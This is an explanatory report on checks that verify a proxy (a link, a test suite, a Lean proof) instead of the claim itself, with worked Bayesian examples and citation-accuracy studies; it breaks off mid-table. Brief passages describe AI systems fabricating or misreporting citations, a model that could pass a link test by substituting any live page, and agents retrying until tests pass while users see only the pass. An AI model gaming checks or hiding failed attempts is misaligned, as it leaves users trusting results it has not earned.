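# Cheap checks that verify a proxy rather than the claim itself

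## What does it mean for a check to verify a proxy instead of the claim?

A check verifies a proxy when it tests something easier than the statement people want to rely on. For example, an editor confirms that a reference exists, a programmer runs a test suite, or a mathematician has software check every step of a proof. These checks are quick because they skip the harder work of testing the statement itself. A passing result establishes the easier thing, but does not by itself establish the statement.

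A language model might write that a drug halved relapses and cite a clinical trial with a link. The link opens and the trial is real, but it measured side effects and has no data on relapses.

In another example, a firm wants software that counts how many days each customer has left to pay. The finished program passes all forty of its tests, but both the program and the tests count calendar days, while the firm's contracts specify working days.

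The same thing can happen with a theorem. Suppose a mathematician translates a conjecture about numbers into the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and Lean accepts a proof of the translated statement. If the translation mistakenly added a condition that no number meets, the statement is true only because it applies to no numbers, and the original conjecture remains unproven.

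These examples are invented, to keep them simple. Here is how they break down:

| Case | Claim | Check | Proxy | Bridging assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The trial supports the sentence about relapses | Open the link | The trial exists | Whoever cites a real source reports it correctly |
| Program | The program tells the firm how long each customer has left to pay | Run the tests | The program gives the expected output on forty inputs | The expected outputs are what the firm needs, and other inputs behave the same way |
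| Theorem | The proof settles the conjecture | Run Lean on the proof | The formal statement follows from Lean's axioms | The formal statement means what the conjecture means |

The *claim* is the proposition a reader or user wants to rely on. The *check* is a procedure that returns pass or fail, and the *proxy* is the proposition that a pass establishes. The *bridging assumption* is that the claim is true, or probably true, when the proxy holds. A *false pass* occurs when the check passes but the claim is false, as in all three examples.

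Whether a pass is false depends on which claim the check is meant to support. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as a paper with a Lean formalization. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the paper, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean's acceptance of the code is therefore evidence that the problem is solved, but almost no evidence that the paper's argument holds.

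### A faulty check and a failed bridging assumption

Sometimes a check gets its own proxy wrong, as when a reference lookup returns the record of a different paper with a similar title. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a more unusual case. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code, and the two disagreed for one string-slicing function. For a one-byte slice at a very large position, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean 4.33.1 showed blue checkmarks next to a bogus proof, a few lines long, of Fermat's Last Theorem.

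The formal statement in that stunt was fine, and the theorem is true, so somebody who trusted the checkmarks would have ended up with a correct belief by luck. But nobody had derived the statement from Lean's standard axioms, which is what the checkmarks should establish. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, and Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms revealed the trick by listing an extra one. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. How much a user should worry depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which need protection only against innocent mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which need further steps.

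When a bridging assumption fails, the check works and the proxy is true, but the claim is still false. In a December 2025 thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Violeta Hernández distinguished compiler tricks from cases where "the theorem statement being claimed isn't even the correct one". Patching Lean would not help in those cases, because Lean correctly checked the statement it was given. From here on, this report discusses failed bridging assumptions.

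### Kimball and Boehm

Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, called this problem an error of the third kind, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Statistics textbooks already described the first two kinds, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one.

Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and drew on real consultations. In one, an engineer studying corrosion brought a busy statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. The engineer explained that the method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7 and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the full distribution, assuming it was normal. The statistician handed over a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which was a good answer to that question. But the 19 numbers were diameters fixed in advance by the timing of the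 measurements, not a sample of particle sizes. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage was larger than each diameter. The percentages were the random quantities, so the engineer needed a different method, probit analysis.

The mistake came to light only because one of the engineer's computed values happened to fall far outside the range of a table in the reprint. The engineer rechecked the arithmetic, which was correct, and then went back to the statistician. No amount of rechecking the arithmetic could have revealed the mistake. Kimball suspected that many such errors never surface.

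Kimball mostly blamed poor communication between the researcher, who doesn't explain the whole problem, and the consultant, who doesn't ask. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, a later paper that takes up the idea, more harshly criticizes many statisticians for pursuing mathematically tractable questions instead of the ones researchers need answered. That explanation is closer to what happens with a cheap check, where people choose the substitute question because they can answer it.

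Software engineers independently drew a similar distinction. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that an engineer who writes a correct program for an arbitrary specification has done only part of the job. The engineer must also help work out an appropriate specification and make sure the result is useful to people. Boehm described an order-processing project whose programmers followed the best structured methods of the day but put too little effort into defining what the whole system should do. The resulting system was less efficient and more error-prone than the cumbersome manual procedure that preceded it.

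In 1984 Boehm summarized the difference between verification and validation in two questions that textbooks still repeat. SysML Forum's *How does SysML enable Requirements Verification and Validation (V&V)?* gives them as "Am I building the product right?" for *verification* and "Am I building the right product?" for *validation*. Verification compares the product with its specification, while validation concerns whether it is fit for the work it has to do. In this report's terms, verification establishes a proxy ("the program meets its specification"), and the bridging assumption is that the specification describes what people need.

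The distinction is easy to lose. UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) quote the same two questions but define validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements. Under that definition, validation also checks the software only against a written document, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the document is right.

### Why cheap checks test proxies

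Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, advises engineers to replace requirements that nobody can test with versions that anybody can. "Real-time response to status queries" becomes an answer within 2 seconds for one type of query and within 10 seconds for another. "Adequate" memory for growth becomes an extra 25%. This is good advice, since vague requirements hide disagreements that are very expensive when they come out later. Each testable version is still a proxy for the original claim. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether an answer came within 2 seconds, but someone who understands the operator's work has to decide whether that is fast enough for what the operator is trying to do.

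In general, a machine can follow a rule to check whether a record exists, a file compiles or an output matches a stored value. Judging support, purpose or meaning is harder because it requires understanding the material.

Citation checks vary in how closely they test the claim itself. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks for citations in AI-written research reports, ranked by difficulty. The easiest requests the page and records whether readable content comes back, which takes no language model. The next gives a judge model (a language model used to grade an output) up to 5,000 characters of the source and asks whether it covers the same topic as the sentence. The hardest has a judge model compare the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the source. The 14 models tested did far worse on the hardest check than on the easiest. Even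 the hardest check tests a proxy of sorts, because it records whether a judge model found support. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to bring them into line with human judgement.

In the extreme case, judging the work takes as much knowledge as doing it, so checking it is easy only if that expertise is readily available. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of a statistical analysis, where verifying that the analysis suits the data takes the same statistical knowledge as choosing it.

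*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good verifier as sound (what it accepts is true), cheap (running it takes far less work than producing a candidate) and robust (a system trained against it cannot learn to get false claims through). According to the paper, such verifiers exist today only for proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games. That seems right, but those verifiers are sound only about formal objects. Running the payment program shows which number it prints, but not whether the contract meant working days.

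Somebody also has to write the standard that the machine applies, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) identifies an overlooked difficulty in doing so. Comparing an answer with a given key or running a finished test suite is easy. Writing the key or the tests requires enough understanding to think up the acceptable answers from scratch, and whatever the writer forgets becomes an error in everything that relies on that key or suite.

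### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Checking an answer is sometimes faster than producing it. A hard sudoku takes an hour to solve and a minute to check, and much of AI training relies on tasks like this. But when a machine can write a long report in minutes, judging whether the report is sound takes longer than writing it.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that producing a plausible scientific paper used to require expertise and months of labor, which kept out much bad work before any reviewer saw it. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly observed in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, but AI has broken that signal. Skimming the prose was a quick check, and its bridging assumption, that competent writing indicates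 competent work, held up fairly well when people needed expertise to write that way.

Ma adds that an author constructs an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. AI has reduced the work of constructing arguments much more than the work of verifying them. Ma doubts that better AI alone will close this gap, partly because less scrupulous people can always use worse systems to flood reviewers. This reasoning is weaker where machines can do the whole check, as they can for the steps of a formal proof.

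*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, considers a fixed budget *B* when every candidate result uses *g* to generate and *v* to check. The budget then covers *B* / (*g* + *v*) candidates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *B* is 6,000, *g* is 10 and *v* is 50, which allows 100 candidates. If AI cuts *g* from 10 to 1, the total rises only to 117, and it would reach only 120 if generation used none of the budget. Checking is now the bottleneck. If a 1-unit automatic check then replaces the 50-unit expert reading, the same budget covers 3,000 candidates. That makes the automatic check tempting, but it tests something other than the claim itself.

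A cheap check looks fairly good compared with no check at all, which takes even less effort. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will often skip verification, because scarce expertise and slow feedback keep it expensive while the cost of automating work collapses, and the resulting bottleneck doesn't stop anyone from deploying the output.

The volume of mathematical proof already exceeds what people can read. Referees at a leading journal spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which ran to hundreds of pages plus heavy computation, and could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did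 it*. No referee will read that much code, so a machine will have to do any checking.

### What a pass does establish

A check on a proxy is most decisive when it fails. If the claim can't be true unless the proxy is, a false proxy shows that the claim is false. For example, a trial that never took place can't support the sentence that cites it. But the check has to be right about the proxy. The link test by Onweller and colleagues also fails pages that time out or block access, and such a page may still support its sentence. A pass rules out one way the claim could be wrong, and how much that should raise confidence depends on probabilities.

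Passing a check can establish a lot, provided people read the result literally. In early 2026 an AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, which established correct behavior on the inputs in that suite. The AI then proved a theorem about the translation. In *Lean*, a talk by the system's chief architect, de Moura (2026) describes the gain over testing as a proof "for every possible input". The theorem, which de Moura printed in a later version of the talk, is that compressing data smaller than one gibibyte at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original. No feasible set of tests could establish that. But a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so it doesn't show that the files get smaller.

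A proof assistant may be most useful for reducing what people still have to judge. The Lean community's checklist, *Did you prove it?*, includes whether the code compiles, whether the build includes the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Simple commands can check most of these. The list also includes whether the work proves what its author claims, and someone has to read the theorem's statement to check that.

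In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean in place of a readable paper. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written several versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library ran the proof through independent checkers and also examined whether the code stated the correct hypothesis, as Business Standard reports in *Riemann puzzle*. Because machines checked the 17 million lines, people had to check only the statement and the definitions behind it, which are short enough to read.

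## How much does a passed check tell us about the claim?

A pass is strong evidence for a claim when false claims rarely pass the check, and weak evidence when they pass about as often as true ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a number. It needs three inputs:

- *π*, the *prior*, is the probability that the claim is true before anyone runs the check.
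- *s* is the share of true claims that pass.
- *f*, the *false-pass rate*, is the share of false claims that pass.

In a large batch of claims, a fraction *sπ* are true and pass, and a fraction *f*(1 − *π*) are false and pass. Nothing else passes, so the probability that a passing claim is true is:

P(true | pass) = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system writes 1,000 sentences with citations. The claim to check is that the source supports the sentence, which is true for 700 of them (*π* = 0.70). A careful reader opens every source and passes 98% of the true claims (*s* = 0.98) and 5% of the false ones (*f* = 0.05). The reader therefore passes 686 true claims and 15 false ones, so the probability that a passed claim is true is 686/701, or about 0.98.

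If we replace the reader with a link test, it also passes 98% of the true claims and fails the rest because their links time out. Of the 300 false claims, 30 cite papers that don't exist, and the test catches all of those. The other 270 cite real papers that don't support the sentence, and the test passes every one, so *f* = 0.90. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 686/956, or about 0.72, up from 0.70 before the test.

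A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *s*/*f*, which is 19.6 for the reader and 1.09 for the link test. If *s* and *f* are equal, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

A failed link is much more informative than a pass. The test fails 14 true claims and 30 false ones, so a failure raises the probability that the claim is false from 30% to 68%. This result depends on the system still inventing papers. If all 300 false claims cited real papers, the test would pass every false claim and fail only good links that timed out. A pass would then very slightly lower confidence in the claim. Checking that a source exists therefore becomes less useful as AI systems stop fabricating citations, even if they misreport real sources as often as before.

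### False-pass rate and false-pass share

The false-pass rate is the fraction of false claims that pass the check, while the *false-pass share* is the fraction of passes that are false. For the link test, the rate is 270/300, or 90%, and the share is 270/956, or 28%. For the careful reader, the rate is 5% and the share is 2%. Someone told that 28% of the link test's passes are false might assume that the test catches most false claims, but it catches one in ten.

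The false-pass share depends on the prior as well as on the check. Suppose the same reader, equally careful, checks a much worse system, whose sources support only 100 of its 1,000 sentences. The reader passes 98 true claims and 45 false ones. The false-pass share is now 31%, which is higher than the link test's share on the better system. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for language models that solve mathematics problems. When the verifier stays the same and the solver gets weaker, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

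The two quantities are easy to confuse, and they can move in opposite directions. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short Python programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The check was each benchmark's original test suite, and the reference judgement was a much larger suite, HumanEval+ or MBPP+. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, which means weaker models had a higher false-pass share.

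Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated the false-pass rate from the HumanEval results those researchers had released. The rate rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier finding, but the earlier paper's main result concerns accuracy among passes, which is a different quantity.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time (invented figures), and that every correct program passes. With Iyengar's rates, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them, presumably because they are subtle. So *f* depends on the model that wrote the programs as well as on the test suite, and it should be measured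 again for each new model.

### Severity

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, starts from testing rather than from probabilities of hypotheses. Her severity requirement, as stated in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), is that a result supports a hypothesis only if the result agrees with the hypothesis and the hypothesis probably would not have passed so well if it were false. In this report's terms, the second condition is a low false-pass rate.

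The link test fails that condition badly as a test of whether a source supports a sentence, because 90% of the false claims would also have passed. It is quite severe as a test of whether the source exists. Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, argues that severity is relative to a particular inference, so one test can be severe for one hypothesis and not for another. She also distinguishes the hypothesis an experiment directly tests from the scientific question behind it, which is very close to the distinction between a proxy and a claim, and warns that a sound experimental result may fail to answer that question.

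An example about swans in the 2025 paper shows how people slip from rejecting one hypothesis to accepting another. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the hypothesis that 90% are white does extremely well by comparison. But the sighting doesn't rule out that 30% or 60% are white. Similarly, a working link is far more likely if the source supports the sentence than if somebody invented the source, but the link would also work if the source were real and said something else.

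The main Bayesian objection to severity is that it leaves out the prior. The philosopher Colin Howson made this objection in 1997 with an example about a rare disease, which Dethier works through with numbers in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*. One person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test is wrong for 5% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. Somebody picked at random tests positive. If this person were healthy, the test would have come back negative 95% of the time, so the hypothesis that they are ill seems to have passed a severe test. But the probability that they are ill is only about 2%, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

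One of Mayo's replies is that severity is meant for hypotheses that have no known frequency of being true. When there is such a frequency, as for a patient drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, Mayo says the statistician can use it. Dethier thinks this reply is correct, and points out that the founders of classical statistics made the same distinction.

Another reply, which I don't find decisive, is that Howson's reasoning has an absurd consequence. In Mayo's version, one woman in 2,000 has breast cancer and 1% of healthy women get an abnormal result, so a woman with an abnormal result still has about a 95% chance of being healthy. If evidence for a hypothesis is good whenever the hypothesis is highly probable given that evidence, the lab should report every abnormal result as good evidence of health. But a Bayesian can instead measure evidence by how much it changes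 a probability. The abnormal result raises the probability of cancer from 0.05% to about 5%, so it is strong evidence of cancer even though cancer remains unlikely.

Mayo also argues that scientists want to know how well somebody has probed a hypothesis, which is different from how probable it is. Dethier supports this with a lottery example. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be almost certain of losing but doesn't know it before the draw, because they would believe the same thing if they held the winning ticket. Similarly, a reader could be 98% confident in a citation because a careful person checked it, or because the system that wrote it is right 98% of the time and nobody has checked this one. The probabilities are equal, but only in the first case has anyone done anything that could have exposed a bad citation.

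The last reply concerns Isaac, a student who passes a college-readiness test with the same 5% error rates. In his town, only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. If that rate is the prior, Isaac has only a 2% probability of being ready despite his excellent score, so there was little point in taking the test. Mayo objects that a frequency in the town isn't a probability about Isaac. Dethier finds the case troubling for Bayesians but doubts that it will convert any of them.

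For cheap checks, much of this dispute goes away once we ask where the claim came from. A citation drawn from a batch written by one AI system is like the randomly chosen patient. People can measure how often that system's citations fail, and by Mayo's own account they should then use that rate. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't come from any obvious batch, and experts may disagree widely about the prior, so it makes sense to report how likely the check was to catch an error and let readers supply their own priors. People need to know *f* whether they use a measured failure rate or their own prior.

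### Retrying until something passes

So far we have assumed that each claim gets one chance to pass, but AI systems often get many. A coding agent writes a program, runs the tests, and tries again until they pass, and the user sees only the final program.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 problems, half are easy and half are hard. On each try, the system has a 0.5 probability of solving an easy problem and no chance of solving a hard one. The check passes every right answer (*s* = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.05), and the system submits the first answer that passes.

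| Tries allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 75 | 87% |
| 5 | 929 | 273 | 77% |
| 20 | 952 | 689 | 58% |
| No limit | 952 | 1,048 | 48% |

With one try, the check accepts 500 right answers, 25 wrong answers to easy problems and 50 wrong answers to hard ones. By the twentieth try, no easy problems remain. The system has had 20 tries at each hard problem, and the probability that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The check's false-pass rate is still 5% per answer, but the whole procedure passes 64% of the problems that the system can't solve.

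Mayo calls this sort of problem a biasing selection effect, meaning that someone generates or selects results in a way that makes a false hypothesis likely to pass. It is central to Mayo's disagreement with van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who hold that the strength of evidence depends only on how probable the actual data are under the competing hypotheses. In their view, it doesn't matter what the experimenter would have done if the data had come out differently.

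In the retry example, the two sides can agree as long as they count the failed tries as data. An answer that passes on the first try is right 87% of the time. One that first passes on the fifth try is right 38% of the time, and one that first passes on the tenth is right 2% of the time, because after nine rejections the problem is almost certainly hard. The trouble comes when the user sees only the pass. If a coding agent also reported how many attempts it had made, its user would have much better information than a green checkmark alone provides.

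The decline comes entirely from the mixture of problems. Iyengar proves that on a single problem, with fixed chances of a right answer and of a false pass, retrying raises the chance that an answer is accepted but doesn't change the chance that the accepted answer is right. On an easy problem in the example, that chance is 95% whether the system gets one try or 20.

In 2024, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough, Stroebl and colleagues showed that retrying can't filter out wrong answers that the check accepts. Those answers limit accuracy however much computing power is available. On HumanEval+, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The tasks split fairly cleanly into easy and hard ones, as in the example above. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers classed 58% of tasks as easy,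 with an 87% chance of success per try, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests rejected 75% of wrong programs. At those rates, 16% of passes would be false if the model had one try per task, and 28% if it could retry until a program passed.

Suppose a correct program earns 1 point, a false pass loses 4 points and computing is free. For all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in this comparison, the best limit was five tries or fewer. If the penalty for a false pass is large enough, it is best not to try at all. The arithmetic behind these limits will also apply to current models, but the four models tested are obsolete and their particular limits will not carry over.

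The paper treats proof checkers as an exception because they don't accept invalid proofs. A passed check does show that the formal statement has been proved. But if the system can also retry its translation of the problem into formal language, proof checkers are no longer an exception, since the system may eventually find a mistranslation that is easy to prove.

Checking each answer several times does not always make a pass more informative. Iyengar tested repeated checks using released verdicts from eight judge models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A single call to a random judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while a majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The ratio *s*/*f* fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so a pass from nine votes was slightly weaker evidence than a pass from one. The judges shared their mistakes, and a third of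 the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Voting did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the final success rate there by 4.8 percentage points.

Adding more tests can similarly help little, because if the test writer misunderstands the task, the extra tests repeat the misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks with a false premise, where a system used model-written tests to pick one of 64 candidate programs. On HumanEval+, going from 5 tests to 30 made almost no difference to how often the system picked a wrong program when a right one was available, and on MBPP it made only a modest difference.

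### Three ways to measure false passes

People usually don't know *s* or *f* for the checks they rely on, so they have to measure these values. The methods differ in how much effort they take and which quantity they measure.

Experts can estimate the false-pass share by reviewing a random sample of passes. If they read 200 passes and find 8 false ones, the share is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Small samples reveal little about rare errors. If experts find no false passes among 50, the true share could still be as high as about 6%. The false-pass share is the most useful number for somebody who sees only passes and wants to know how far to trust them. To estimate the false-pass rate, experts also need to review a random sample of fails, because that rate depends on how many false claims the check caught.

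A second method is to plant errors and count how many pass the check. If 90 out of 100 pass, the false-pass rate is 90% for errors of that kind. Calculating the share also requires knowing how common errors are in real use. Mayo describes the general idea as learning about errors by simulating them or by comparing an instrument with a known standard. For example, a driver can detect a small error in an odometer by driving a long, known distance.

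This method's weakness is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. A link checker would have a measured false-pass rate near zero if the planted errors were all made-up papers, and near 100% if they were all misreported real papers. Iyengar's range of 1.5% to 31% for the same test suites is a reason for caution. A check tested on errors made by a weak model, or by a person who swaps a few numbers, could look much stricter than it will be against a strong model's mistakes.

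The third method is to run a stronger second check, as Stroebl and colleagues did with the larger test suites. One HumanEval task asks for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that did this but also truncated every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but failed the larger suite, which included decimals. Researchers who run the second check on everything get both the rate and the share, while running it only on passes gives just the share. Either way, these figures are relative to the second check. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the false passes if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them.

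### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Experts can't read tens of thousands of outputs, so researchers often ask a judge model how common some error is. The judge misses some errors and flags some outputs that are fine, so the share that it flags is a biased estimate. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening:

*θ* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

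Here *θ* is the true share of outputs that contain the error, and *a* is the share of all outputs that the judge flags. *Se*, the *sensitivity*, is the share the judge flags among outputs that contain the error. *Sp*, the *specificity*, is the share the judge doesn't flag among outputs without the error.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula as follows. The judge flags a fraction *Se* of the outputs that have the error and a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those that don't, so *a* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*). Solving for *θ* gives the correction. If the error is that the claim is false and a flag counts as a fail, then *Se* is 1 − *f*, *Sp* is *s* and *θ* is 1 − *π*. This is the same arithmetic as before, used to work out the prior from the check's results.

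Suppose that a judge flags 20% of outputs. With *Se* = 0.60 and *Sp* = 0.95, the corrected error rate is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. With *Se* = 0.90 and *Sp* = 0.85, it is 0.05/0.75, or 7%. The corrected rate is above 20% for the first judge because it misses many errors, and well below 20% for the second because it raises many false alarms. The difference is proportionally larger among the outputs that pass, where about 14% of the first judge's passes contain the error, compared with less than 1% of the second's.

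*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with *Se* and *Sp* estimated from a calibration set, a smaller collection of outputs with trusted labels. When the thing being counted is rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on a few false alarms in the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others, and the researchers applied the resulting correction to a set of 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 flagged 5% of some group of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. With just one more mistake on the 94 dissimilar calibration pairs, it would be 0.9%.

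The formula is also unreliable for weak judges. If *Se* + *Sp* is close to 1, the judge flags good and bad outputs at nearly the same rate, and the correction divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable. Nor can the formula correct for a judge that flags nothing, because with *a* = 0 the corrected figure is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

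A less visible problem is that the correction assumes *Se* and *Sp* are the same for the calibration set and the outputs of interest. Researchers would like to calibrate a judge once and reuse it for many models. But Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models cleared a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. Calibrating a judge on the smaller model would therefore overestimate its sensitivity on the larger one, making the larger model's corrected error rate too low. Adjusting the threshold separately for each model removed the difference, but this fix isn't available for a plain pass/fail test, which has no threshold to adjust.

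### The reference judgement is also a proxy

Each of these measurements compares a check with a reference judgement, which can also be wrong. In 28 MBPP+ tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that every program that passed the original tests failed the larger test suite, whichever model had written it, mainly because the suite compared very large numbers incorrectly. Had they kept those tasks, they would have counted sound programs as false passes. They dropped them, along with another 29 tasks in which some programs passed the larger suite but failed the original tests, which shouldn't happen if the larger suite is strictly tougher. They also assumed that any program that passed the full suite was correct, and acknowledged that if this was wrong, the true number of false passes was higher.

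Human experts also miss errors, and the effect is worst when they miss the same ones as the check. In 1,000 outputs of which 273 contain an error, the judge with *Se* = 0.60 and *Sp* = 0.95 catches 164 of the 273. If the experts who label the calibration set recognize only 80% of the errors, or 218, including all those the judge catches, then the judge's measured sensitivity is 164/218, or 75%, instead of 60%. The correction then gives an error rate of 22% instead of 27%. It accurately estimates the share of outputs that the experts would call wrong, which is lower than the share that actually contain errors.

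More calibration data from the same experts would make the 22% more precise but wouldn't move it toward 27%. Sometimes there is no single expert verdict to recover, as when a software project's maintainers disagree about whether to accept a change. A more useful reference tests something closer to the claim and tends to make different mistakes from the check. Someone who reads the cited paper is a better reference for a link test than a second link test. A second judge model is a doubtful reference for the first, because Iyengar's eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

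## How often does a real citation fail to support its sentence?

In medical journals, about one quotation in six misreports its source, and about one in twelve does so seriously. A "quotation" here is any statement credited to a source, with or without quotation marks. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations against their cited sources. The pooled error rate was 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

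About half of these errors were major (8.0% of all quotations), which usually means the source doesn't support the statement at all. For example, one statement that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome cited a source that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors are slips like writing "42 patients" where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also counts secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review that repeats a finding instead of the original study. The review may still support the sentence, so the 8.0% is a better measure than the total of *unsupported citations*, meaning citations to a real source that does not support the sentence.

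The rate showed no trend between 1984 and 2022, so it was this high long before anyone used ChatGPT to write papers. It varied a lot between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The people judging the quotations agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. Most of the quotations came from peer-reviewed articles, where authors, referees and editors had missed the errors.

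### Checking links and titles

Someone checking a citation can ask whether the link opens, whether the bibliographic details match a real publication, whether that publication is on the right topic, and whether it supports the exact sentence that cites it. Each question is harder to answer than the one before, and software can now answer the easiest ones well.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten AI systems, most of them released in 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open, depending on the system. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as invented if the archive had never saved it. Invented addresses made up 3% to 13% of all links.

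They then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working links help readers, but the tool doesn't check the page's content. A model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with a link to any live page.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks references with a program that searches databases and the web for each reference's title and accepts the reference if it finds a title at least 90% similar. The researchers reviewed 800 of the program's verdicts by hand and found 8 mistakes. The program is therefore very accurate about whether a publication with that title exists, but it doesn't check the authors, year or content.

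Xu and colleagues also ran the program on 56,381 papers from AI and computer-security conferences and checked the suspicious references by hand. From 2020 to 2025, 1.07% of the papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or had badly wrong details. The share rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. In biomedicine, a study in *The Lancet* found a *fabricated citation*, one whose source does not exist, in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which summarizes that study, gives the total as 4,046 fabrications among 125.6 million references, or about one in 31,000. Even if the study missed most fabrications, they are still far rarer in published medicine than major misquotations.

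### Topic and support in AI-written reports

The pages that AI research agents cite are usually live and on the right topic, but they support the sentence citing them much less often. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues reported results for 14 models on 130 research queries. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each of their three checks.

| Model | Link opens | Topic matches | Facts supported |
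|---|---|---|---|
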